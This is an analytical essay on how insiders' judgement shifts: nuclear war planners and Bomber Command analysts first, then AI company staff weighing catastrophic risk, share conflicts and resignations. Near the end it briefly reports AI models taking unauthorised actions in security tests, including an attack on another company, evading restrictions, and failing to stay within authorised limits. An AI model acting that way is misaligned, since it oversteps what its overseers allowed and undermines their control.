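In December 1960 Rubel, a former business executive who was then the Pentagon's deputy director of research and engineering, attended a secret briefing on SIOP-62 at the Strategic Air Command's underground headquarters near Omaha. He published a short memoir about it in 2008, when he was in his late eighties, and the journalist Annie Jacobsen retells the scene in *Nuclear War*. The generals sat in rows by rank. Two airmen climbed ladders at either end of a wall of maps and untied red ribbons, and a sheet of clear plastic unrolled over the Soviet Union. Each black mark on it stood for a nuclear explosion. With every new wave of bombers the airmen let down another sheet, and more marks covered Moscow. Rubel was most shocked that the plan put 40 megatons on that city. He equated this with about 4,000 Hiroshima bombs, though the usual estimate of 15 kilotons for that bomb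 makes it nearer 2,700.

A second speaker described the attack on China and showed a chart of deaths from fallout alone. *America's Nuclear War Plan in the 1960s Was Utter Madness* (Jacobsen, 2024) quotes the figure Rubel remembered, 300 million, or half of China's population. Rubel also recalled in his memoir that someone asked whether the planners could leave China out if it was not in the war. General Power replied that they could, but he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would ruin the plan.

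The next morning, at a smaller meeting, General Lemnitzer and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force congratulated the planners on a difficult job. Only General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected. He said calmly that a plan that "murders 300 million Chinese" in a war that might not be theirs was not a good plan, and that it was "not the American way". Nobody supported him. Rubel also said nothing, and regretted it for the rest of his life.

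Rubel was writing 48 years later, and his figure for China is probably wrong. The June 1961 report in Unredacted put the Chinese dead at 104 million. He may have remembered the combined total for China and the Soviet Union, or the chart may have included later fallout deaths that the official tables left out. His memory of Shoup is more reliable, because documents from the time record the same objection.

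Rubel wrote that the briefing reminded him of the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where German officials took about 90 minutes to agree on a programme for murdering the Jews of Europe. He felt he was watching a similar descent into "disciplined, meticulous and energetically mindless groupthink". The comparison is fair to the mood he described, in which capable men treated mass death as a scheduling problem and praised one another for solving it, but it is unfair to the officers because their purpose was different. The officials at Wannsee wanted the Jews dead and had already begun killing them, while the officers in Omaha hoped their threat would make the attack unnecessary.

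If Rubel saw the resemblance in 1960, he judged the plan as harshly as any outsider would have, and working inside kept him from saying so but did not change his judgement. If he saw it later, leaving the Pentagon may have changed his mind. His memoir is weak evidence of when he saw it, since people easily assume that they have always held their current views.

Other men in the room may also have hidden their doubts. According to Burr, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, had proposed an alternative to the Air Force's strategy. Yet in Rubel's account, Burke joined the others in congratulating the planners. A newcomer would have concluded that everyone except Shoup approved, and might have begun to distrust his own reaction.

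### Dyson at Bomber Command

The physicist Freeman Dyson left a fuller record of how his views changed. He joined the Operational Research Section of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command on 25 July 1943, aged 19, after two years at Cambridge, as Dyson (2006), in *A Failure of Intelligence*, recalled. His job was to work out from statistics how to reduce the loss of bombers. In *Freeman Dyson on the Bombing of Civilians* (1979), an extract from his memoir, he listed the positions he had held during the war:

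1. At the start he followed Gandhi and opposed all violence.
2. After a year he decided that non-violent resistance to Hitler would not work, but he still opposed bombing.
3. A few years later he thought that bombing was necessary to win the war and was willing to work for Bomber Command, but he still opposed bombing cities indiscriminately.
4. Once there, he found that Bomber Command was bombing cities indiscriminately, and he decided that this was justified because it was helping to win the war.
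5. A year later he concluded that it was not really helping, but he thought he was justified in trying to save the lives of the bomber crews.
6. In the spring of 1945 he could find no more excuses.

Dyson gave up his pacifism and accepted bombing before he took the job, so the job did not cause those changes. They were also reasonable responses to the war. His later changes are more suspicious, because he kept doing the same work after two discoveries that counted against it. He learned that Bomber Command was doing exactly what he had said he opposed, and he dropped his objection. Then he learned that the bombing was not winning the war, and he found another reason to stay.

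Dyson's last reason for staying was reasonable, because analysts could have saved many crews. Only about a quarter of crews survived a tour of 30 operations, which implies that about 4.5 percent of bombers were lost on each operation. If the analysts had halved that rate, about half the crews would have survived. Dyson thought he had saved nobody himself, although a colleague who fought for better escape hatches saved many lives.

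Working at Bomber Command seems to have left Dyson's judgement about facts intact, but the analysts there were too timid to insist on what they found. Dyson found that a radar meant to warn crews of approaching fighters was useless, and that experienced crews died as often as new ones, although Bomber Command told crews the opposite. He and his boss, Reuben Smeed, thought that removing two gun turrets would make each bomber 50 miles an hour faster and let it fly with five men instead of seven. The head of the section never pressed the commander, Sir Arthur Harris, to do this. Dyson thought that pressing him might have saved thousands of men, and he blamed himself for not taking his own finding about experience seriously enough.

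Whether their feelings changed is less clear, because Dyson's two accounts differ. In 1979 he wrote that nobody in the chain, from the airman aiming the bombs to the analyst calculating probabilities, felt personally responsible, and that "none of us particularly cared" about the people they killed. In 2006 he wrote that some of them were sickened by Harris's ferocity after Dresden. They may have become less indifferent as the war was ending, or one of his memories may be wrong.

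After the Dresden raid, Dyson asked an officer's wife who worked part-time in his section whether it was right to kill German women and babies. She said it was especially good to kill the babies, because in 20 years they would be soldiers. Working inside may not explain her answer, because by Dyson's account the British public also mostly supported the bombing and saw it as a lesson for German civilians. The analysts, who had seen photographs of where the bombs fell, probably had more doubts than the public did.

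Dyson thought governments retreat in the same way. By the summer of 1945, American bombers had burned Tokyo, killing 130,000 people by his figure. He argued that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, could no longer refuse to bomb Hiroshima simply because killing civilians was wrong, unless he was also prepared to stop the fire-bombing.

Dyson's experience at Bomber Command did not persuade him to avoid military work. In the interview *Effect of experiences at Bomber Command*, he said that he had since taken every chance to talk to generals, so that they would hear other points of view.

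### Learning to talk like an expert

Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, tried to observe such a change in herself. In the summer of 1984 she attended a workshop on nuclear strategy for college teachers, then spent a year among the "defense intellectuals" at the university centre that ran it, attending their lectures, talking with them and learning their vocabulary. She described the result in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987).

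Some of the experts' terms were euphemisms, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians. Others moved attention from people to weapons, such as "fratricide" for one American warhead destroying another. Cohn found the language fun to speak, and it gave her a feeling of control. The experts treated her as ignorant when she used ordinary English and listened when she used their terms, but she could no longer say what she wanted to. They had no word for peace, and the nearest term was "strategic stability", which describes a balance between weapons. She also noticed that she thought less about the people the weapons would kill as she became more fluent.

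The official papers on SIOP-62 contain the same kind of language. The Joint Chiefs of Staff began their briefing for Kennedy by calling the plan the "optimum employment" of American atomic forces, and the plan listed cities as "urban-industrial targets".

Cohn's study is good evidence of how such a change feels, because she opposed nuclear weapons when she arrived and watched her own reactions. But she was one observer at a university, not among the target planners, and she remained opposed enough to publish a sharp critique. Jargon also does not always stop people from answering plain questions, since the Joint Chiefs promptly answered Ellsberg's question about deaths. It is more worrying that so few people inside had asked it.

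### The comparison with Nazi professionals

*The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen, compares German professionals who took part in the Holocaust with American physicists, strategists and officers. It draws on Lifton's interviews with survivors of Hiroshima and doctors who had worked for the Nazis. Lifton and Markusen argued that both groups of professionals protected themselves by "psychic numbing", a loss of feeling about what their work would do. Some people also went through "doubling", in which they formed a second self to do the work while the first remained a kind parent or a conscientious doctor.

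One objection to this comparison, and to Rubel's, is that the Americans had a different purpose. Lifton and Markusen accepted this. They were comparing how ordinary professionals become able to take part in mass killing, which does not depend on their having the same motive.

A stronger objection is that calm is poor evidence of numbing, because a weapons designer who has thought carefully about deterrence and believes in it will also be calm. If a critic treats the designer's calm as numbness and his distress as a sign that the numbness is failing, nothing the designer says could show that he is thinking clearly. Surgeons also learn not to feel everything their patients feel, and most people think this improves the surgeons' judgement.

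### Designers at peace with their work

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, went to live in Livermore, California, in the late 1980s to study the people who designed them. He had no security clearance, so he could not watch them at work. Instead he shared houses with laboratory employees, went to their churches and interviewed them at length. He published his findings in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

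Many of the designers did not fit Gusterson's expectations. They included liberals, regular churchgoers and people who had opposed the Vietnam War. Most had thought about the ethics of their work and felt at peace with it, because they believed that nuclear weapons prevented wars and that nobody would use them. Gusterson rejected the idea that they were numb or in denial.

Gusterson thought new designers learned this view along with their physics, from older colleagues and from the shared experience of secrecy. Each successful nuclear test also showed a designer that the weapons behaved as he predicted, and Gusterson thought this made the whole system of deterrence seem controllable. But a designer cannot learn from a test how a frightened president will behave. People at the laboratory also treated ethics as a private matter, so colleagues seldom challenged one another's conclusions.

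Part of the agreement at Livermore may be due to recruitment. Suppose that half of 1,000 young physicists approve of weapons work, and that a laboratory attracts 40 percent of those who approve and 4 percent of those who don't. It then hires 200 supporters and 20 opponents, so 91 percent of its staff approve on their first day. If half of the opponents later resign, the share rises to 95 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

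### Bandura's eight mechanisms

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura described eight mechanisms that let people with ordinary moral standards do harm without feeling that they have broken those standards. Each has a parallel in nuclear planning.

| Mechanism | What a person does | Example from war planning |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents harm as serving a good cause | The Strategic Air Command's motto, "Peace Is Our Profession" |
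| Euphemistic labelling | Uses mild words for harmful acts | Calling cities "urban-industrial targets" |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares the harm with something worse | Judging a raid that kills a million people by the toll of SIOP-62 |
| Displacement of responsibility | Holds an authority responsible instead | A target planner says that only the president can order the attack |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads responsibility over a group | Each of 1,300 planners, by Jacobsen's count, did a small part |
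| Distortion of consequences | Ignores or minimises the harm | Leaving fire out of the casualty estimates |
| Dehumanisation | Stops seeing victims as individual people | Treating Chinese villagers as part of a "Sino-Soviet bloc" |
| Attribution of blame | Says the victims brought it on themselves | Blaming Soviet civilians for their government's seizure of Berlin |

Some of the thoughts people use to justify this work may be true. Kaysen's raid might have killed far fewer people than SIOP-62, and a president normally had to give the order. Bandura's list helps identify possible self-deception, but each claim still has to be checked. Leaving fire out of the damage estimates fails that check, because the planners knew that fire would cause damage too.

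Experiments show that some of the mechanisms can change behaviour. Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) asked students to punish other people's mistakes with what they thought were electric shocks. Students gave stronger shocks when they had overheard an assistant describe those people as animals, and when they shared responsibility for the strength of the shock.

Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) gave questionnaires to staff at prisons in three southern American states. Execution team members justified executions, disclaimed responsibility and dehumanised the prisoners more than guards who took no part. Bandura's theory predicts this difference, but taking part in executions may not have caused it, because people who already thought this way may have been more willing to join the teams.

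A person can also do harm and keep his standards, as many traders in Ziegler's vaccine experiment did.

### What obedience experiments can explain

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale are the best-known evidence that ordinary people will harm others when an authority tells them to. In the version he published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another man, who was really an actor, an electric shock for each wrong answer, and to raise the voltage by 15 volts each time. Twenty-six continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, although the actor had pounded on the wall and then stopped answering.

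If the men in Milgram's experiment were just following orders, it has little to do with RAND, because nobody ordered Ellsberg to work there and he could have left for a university. But the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have reinterpreted the results as "engaged followership". They think the men continued because they believed in the scientific project and wanted to help it succeed. They point out that the experimenter's strongest prompt, "You have no other choice, you must go on", worked badly. In a partial repetition of the experiment that Jerry Burger published in 2009, everyone who heard it refused. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experimenter used that prompt only on people who had already resisted three milder ones.

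Engaged followership fits weapons workers much better than obedience does, since most of them volunteered and believed they were preventing a war. It explains why people who believe in a cause do harmful work for it, but not how they come to believe in it. Milgram's participants spent an hour in a laboratory, while a planner might spend twenty years in his job. Still, Dyson's standards gave way a little at a time during the war, much as Milgram's procedure raised the voltage in small steps, so that a man who had just given 285 volts had no obvious reason to stop at 300.

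### Telling distortion from a change of mind

An insider who comes to approve of his work may do so because he has learned more. An analyst who sees how bombers could survive a surprise attack might reasonably conclude that deterrence is safer than he had thought. Showing that the job distorted his judgement would require evidence that, without the job, he would have reached a different conclusion from the same facts.

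In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the evidence from a lawsuit, assigned each person a side, and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When people learned their side before reading the evidence, 28 percent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. The people and the facts were alike in both conditions, so having a side while reading must have affected how they understood the evidence. These roles lasted one session. A career in weapons planning could have a larger effect, but it also gives people more time to notice their mistakes.

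Military postings could provide better evidence about weapons work, because officers often do not choose them. Researchers could question similar officers before some of them joined a targeting staff, again during the posting, and several years later. If only the planners became more favourable to the plan, recruitment could not explain the difference. To test whether the job had distorted the planners' judgement or they had just learned more, researchers could give the other officers the same information about the plan. If those officers still disagreed with the planners, the job itself would be the likelier cause of the change.

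Researchers could also ask insiders and outsiders questions with known answers, such as how many people a past bombing raid killed or how often a warning system had failed. Insiders should do better, because they know more. If they do worse, and their errors all make the work look safer or more necessary, they are probably protecting a belief. The Air Force overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, which fits this pattern, though the Army and Navy also guessed too high.

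Some people condemn the work after they leave, but this does not prove that working inside had distorted their judgement. Rubel and Ellsberg may have judged the work more clearly after leaving, but Ellsberg also joined a movement that expected him to oppose nuclear weapons, and new colleagues can distort a person's judgement as easily as old ones.

As a simpler test, a contributor can write down before he starts what would make him resign, and give the list to someone outside the project. He may sometimes be right to change the list later, but he would have to explain the change to someone who does not share his reasons for staying. Dyson's list in 1943 would have included the indiscriminate bombing of cities, so he would have had to explain why he was staying almost as soon as he arrived.

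## Building AI systems while expecting a possible catastrophe

In November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published his reasons for taking the job and some that might make him leave. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, studying how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future. He wrote that Anthropic might play an important part in this, that no company had an adequate plan for preventing it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

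His new colleagues include people who are about as worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees are more concerned. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer was 5 percent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

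A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, more than the 600 million that Ellsberg thought would die if leaders carried out SIOP-62. But the planners knew roughly what their bombs would do, while Carlsmith's percentage is a judgement about AI systems that nobody has built yet, and other informed people put the risk far lower. The rest of this section is about people who believe the high figures and build the systems anyway.

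### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith thought the only good reason to try now to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was that someone else might build it anyway. He did not claim that its benefits were currently worth the risk. He thought even someone who cared only about people alive today should probably prefer to wait at least a few years while researchers learned more about safety. He wanted a global agreement that nobody would build it until the science was much better.

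He had spent much of the previous year writing up the best plan he could find for making superintelligence safe. Under that plan, unless people were lucky and the science needed no great advance, they would have to use AI systems they did not fully understand, and perhaps could not trust, to make rapid progress in a field where the worst mistakes leave no chance to try again.

Carlsmith nevertheless thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading AI company can study the most powerful models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, set standards that others copy, and argue for regulation or a pause. He judged that these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race between companies, and he felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He admitted that the comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He was also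 wary of any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing even when that would severely damage its business.

He thought that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, that would not settle whether he should work there. According to a footnote, the main reason to avoid a harmful organisation is that an employee should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing. But one person's work can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, and its 2,000 employees contribute equally, so that each adds 0.0005 points, or 40,000 expected deaths. If one employee also does safety work that lowers the risk by 0.001 points, that work prevents 80,000 expected deaths, and the employee prevents 40,000 on balance. But nobody can measure such small changes in risk, and if the employee has overestimated the safety work by more than a factor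 of two, they should have stayed away.

Carlsmith recognised that a job with good effects might still be wrong to take. He did not try to settle this, and relied on his intuition that people he knew who worked on safety at AI companies, including Hubinger, were right to do so. He thought the same of some people at companies more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. If he was right about them, a rule against ever working for a harmful organisation must be mistaken. However, his intuition is weak evidence, because he knew these people and was about to become a colleague of some of them.

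In another footnote, Carlsmith considered whether Anthropic should stop unilaterally, on the ground that every company would be better off if all of them stopped. That argument would make sense if the others reasoned as Anthropic does, because its choice would then be a good guide to theirs. But he noted that some competitors profess views suggesting they would carry on whatever anyone else did. His position resembles Fermi's on the hydrogen bomb. Carlsmith did think a time might come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

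Carlsmith's job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He conceded that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such instructions, in which case better instructions would not help much. He and Anthropic had agreed that he could write freely about anything except his work there, as long as he spoke only for himself. If the job stopped him from writing as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

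Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, made a smaller commitment when he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he said he would go for one year, partly because he could leave after two months if it went badly, while starting a nonprofit would have committed him for two or three years. He did not trust Anthropic completely and thought nobody should trust any company completely. He also planned to reconsider if human-level AI began to look possible within a few years. People who set a fixed date have to decide again whether to stay, which Dyson did not have to do at Bomber Command. But leaving does not undo the work they have already done, as Rotblat found.

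### The case for staying away

Other people with the same fears say everyone should refuse these jobs. They argue that the main product of a leading AI company is more powerful AI, and that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so almost anyone who joins brings the danger nearer. They think this includes safety researchers. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a way to make models do what people want, but it also turned them into chatbots that companies could sell. Safety work can also give a company an excuse to continue.

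These critics doubt that insiders can achieve what they hope to. An employee who plans to raise the alarm may never see the crucial evidence, because companies can restrict it to senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and if the danger grows gradually he may keep waiting for clearer proof until it is too late. Anyone who wants to slow the company down would first have to gain influence there, and would have to still want to slow it down by then.

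In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), Holly Elmore told people at these companies to quit. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In 2016 she had favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, because it was small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks that opportunity had gone by the time ChatGPT succeeded, when the companies had a valuable product and a race to win. She argued that one more employee among a thousand will not change such a company and will be corrupted by working there.

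A reader asked Elmore whether less careful people would replace those who quit. She answered that almost nothing would change inside the companies. Her main concern was that people who work for an AI company, hope to work for one or have friends there are slower to tell the public how dangerous the technology is. She thought public pressure was what could stop it. Critics replied that employees know more and are taken more seriously, and that halting AI would be harder than reaching any past arms treaty because AI is so commercially valuable. Elmore thought treaties had at least been shown to work, unlike alignment.

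This disagreement depends on quantities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments stop the race for long enough to solve the safety problem, and that superintelligence then turns out well 80 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if the race continues. A researcher who joins a company and raises the 20 percent to 20.01 percent saves 720,000 lives in expectation, if the alternative is extinction. But if his joining lowers the chance of a halt by more than 0.015 percentage points, he does more harm than good. One researcher's silence probably lowers that chance by less than this, but a whole profession's silence could lower it by much more.

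When Carlsmith announced his move, Elmore called him a "Sellout". A journalist quoted in Elmore's post *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”* had been somewhat understanding of Carlsmith's anguished reasoning, but Elmore's reaction made him ask whether he had been too forgiving. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviewed Elmore about whether to publicly shame people who take such jobs. Shaming could make the jobs less attractive, as Glover thought a respected chemist's refusal might. But it falls hardest on people who explain their doubts, because an engineer who joins without publishing anything gives critics nothing to quote.

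### Advice that depends on the job

The careers charity 80,000 Hours takes a position between those of Carlsmith's critics and his future employers. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) favours work on alignment, on policies for releasing models safely, and on security that prevents thieves from copying a model. Such work may reduce the risk even if the company as a whole increases it. The charity advises against most other jobs, including sales, fundraising, design and research on more powerful models, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders, because these jobs mainly help the company succeed and bring superintelligence closer.

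80,000 Hours also accepts that there may be reasons to move quickly. If AI progress slows now while computing power keeps growing, it might later come in a sudden jump that leaves less time to adapt. A careful company that moves quickly might also keep careless ones out of the lead. The organization still calls it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress.

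In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times that someone else would have done his work if he hadn't, which he called "the normal excuse". He was 75 and had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, so he was explaining a finished career rather than deciding whether to take a job. The charity 80,000 Hours gives this excuse little weight. It points out that a company usually offers a post to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do less. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that skilled people are scarce.

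In one of its footnotes, an anonymous adviser makes a related argument. About 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, the adviser noted, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only one part in 6,000. The adviser thought that a safety-minded person could therefore learn the trade there while doing little harm. But if 6,000 people share equally in a 10 percent chance of extinction, each accounts for more than 130,000 expected deaths. The adviser made the same mistake as Glover's bandits, who took one bean from each bowl.

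The charity recommends that people who do join keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit. Readers of Elmore's post suggested that employees also announce in advance which events would make them leave.

### The dispute over shares

AI companies usually pay their researchers partly in shares. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Zvi's weekly newsletter also noted the sale in November (*AI #195*). An employee who finds that the next model is too dangerous to release could therefore lose a great deal of money if the company acts on that finding.

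After Carlsmith announced his move, a critic asked why he was comfortable taking shares in a company whose products he would help to judge. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest, and thought it was worse for the company's leaders, who have more shares and more influence. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could give money away, but also for security, freedom in his later career and the means to help his family. He said that some of these reasons were not altruistic.

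Another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of his shares hardly affected what he argued for inside the company. He thought his friends, his status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased him much more. A reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. The bargaining experiment by Babcock and her colleagues supports the reader's point, because its participants interpreted the same evidence differently once they had a side.

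An employee's fear for his own life may not protect him from this bias. Suppose that he owns $5 million in shares, and that halting a dangerous model would cost him 40 percent of that, or $2 million, but would lower his own chance of dying by one percentage point. American agencies value a prevented death at somewhat over $10 million when they write safety rules, which makes a one-point reduction worth little more than $100,000. If he valued his life at that rate and cared about nobody else, he would want the company to go ahead.

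One proposal is to pay safety staff in cash instead of shares, at the same total value. Their salaries would still depend on the company's success. Pledging the shares to charity does not fully solve the problem either. One employee says that Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar its early staff donate, on up to half of their shares. Someone who has pledged half of his shares may worry about the share price for the charity's sake. There is also an argument for keeping the shares, since an employee who urges caution at his own expense may persuade colleagues who would also lose money.

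### Where staff changed a decision

The best-documented case of staff influence concerns Google's contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the project, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google also promised that year not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025.

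OpenAI's staff showed even more power in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of not being honest with it. 80,000 Hours recounts that he returned after employees threatened to leave, and that most of the board was replaced by people more acceptable to him. The episode shows that employees of an AI company can overturn a decision as important as who leads it within days if nearly all of them act together, though in this case they did not use that power to slow the work.

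In the spring of 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence resigned, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Around the same time, the public learned that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their shares. OpenAI abandoned this practice in May, which 80,000 Hours attributes to the resulting outcry. Because former employees had helped to expose the practice, this is another documented success, though it concerned their freedom to speak rather than the technology.

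### Where their influence is only supposed

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to let staff criticise their employers, to create an anonymous way to report dangers to regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public when other channels failed. OpenAI had already given up its exit agreements by then, so the letter did not cause that change. In 2025 California passed a law protecting some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The letter probably made such a law easier to argue for, but legislators had other reasons.

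In July 2026 a much larger group, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns, but gave no evidence for the link. Both companies had a more urgent reason to pause, which was to investigate unauthorised actions their models had taken during security tests, including an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

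Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned early in September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that his post drew more than 125 million views. He left Anthropic after only four months, before he owned any of its shares. In November Zvi listed a pledge by Coxon to donate his equity, which presumably came from his time at OpenAI.

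Coxon's resignation clearly changed what people were talking about. Hubinger publicly agreed with his central claim while still working for Anthropic. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he added that current models could not cause extinction and that the company was trying its best. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown within days. It is less clear whether Coxon prompted those calls, because the July letter and the attack on Hugging Face had already drawn their attention to the subject, and a chief executive may take weeks to prepare such a statement.

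Later that month OpenAI paused training again after another agent evaded its restrictions. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If so, the employees who ran the tests and reported the results probably did more to stop that release than the people who signed letters, which supports the view that safety work inside a company can matter. But the effect was short, because OpenAI had already released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the time Zvi was discussing it on 19 November.

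In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Defenders of Anthropic had often cited the policy containing this pledge as proof of the company's good influence, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. Two weeks before the change, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned. Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes his letter, which describes constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He did not say that the pledge was the reason.

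In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) tried to explain such changes. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months before he wrote the letter in late November. He still thought that the company's leaders cared about the world, and he saw this as part of the problem. He thought that employees who believe Anthropic will do more good than its rivals come to see keeping it ahead as a moral duty, which makes it harder for them to accept any precaution that might let a rival overtake it. He recalled that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on more powerful models, then planned to stay near the front without speeding things up, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

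The summary on the Chinese news site DoNews, *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), adds that Zarkesh credited Anthropic for its alignment research, for bringing in outside evaluators and for delaying the training of its next model. But he saw the weakened pledge as a sign of competitive pressure. He also thought his former colleagues were too quick to see OpenAI's safety measures as tactics. If OpenAI was sincere, they would have to ask whether the world needed Anthropic to stay ahead. He noticed only after leaving how far this reasoning had shaped his own judgement.

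Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what would happen as the pressure grew. Zarkesh is better placed to know whether Anthropic had already done so, because he stayed for almost two years and Coxon for four months. But Zarkesh, like Ellsberg, formed part of his view after leaving, during hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, who may also have influenced him.

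### How AI developers differ from war planners

AI developers do not intend to kill anyone. The target planners in Omaha also hoped that nobody would use their plan, but the plan worked by threatening to kill people. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez's argument was about the intention behind that threat, so it does not apply to a researcher who wants a helpful machine and fears that it will get out of control. He would also not be complicit under a legal standard that requires purpose. He may still be reckless, and McMahan's principle about risk counts against him. If he has publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, he cannot claim that he was unaware of the risk.

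The benefits of AI could also be far larger than those of a war plan, which at best leaves the world as it was. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total. Waiting five years to build it would then mean 100 million deaths that it could have prevented. Each percentage point by which waiting lowered the chance of extinction would save, on average, 80 million of the people now alive, so waiting would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered that chance by more than 1.25 points. Large benefits therefore make a strong case for building the technology eventually, but a weaker one for building it before researchers have done what they can to make it safe.

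Developers also have no good counterpart to the argument from deterrence. A company that builds superintelligence first does not make a rival's version safer unless it uses its lead to restrain the rival or to solve the safety problem for everyone. Racing may instead make the rival hurry. 杨 reports that Zarkesh believed Anthropic's progress had sped up the race and might have pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. But developers can learn much more about their rivals than the scientists who feared a German bomb could. People move between the companies, as Coxon did, and can report what their former colleagues believe.

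The case for staying to make things safer is stronger in AI than it was in nuclear war planning. Ellsberg wanted to spare cities that General Power wanted to bomb, whereas the leaders of an AI company do not want their product to kill people, so a safety researcher can appeal to what they already want. But the researcher's success may also lead the company to take more risks, just as better control over nuclear orders made the forces more likely to carry out an attack.

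A planner could say that an elected president would make the decision, but an engineer at an AI company works for executives whom the public did not choose. Coxon called entering the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", a workplace messaging program. Governments can regulate the companies, but where they have not, the excuse that others decide is much weaker than it was at RAND.

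Private control can also restrain a government. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a threat to the supply chain in February 2026 and banned it from government contracts because the company would not allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. The magazine says in an opinion piece that OpenAI and others quickly offered to take its place. If that is right, the refusal kept Anthropic out of the work but did little to prevent it, as defenders of the replaceability argument would expect. The refusal was the company's decision, and nothing shows that its staff forced it.

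Pay gives more reason to doubt the developers' judgement than it gave to doubt the planners'. Ellsberg's decision about his pension was at least consistent with his fears. A researcher who expects a catastrophe within ten years can still sell his shares within two. His high salary also makes it easier to save enough to leave, so he rarely has the excuse of needing the money, as Williams's chemist George did.

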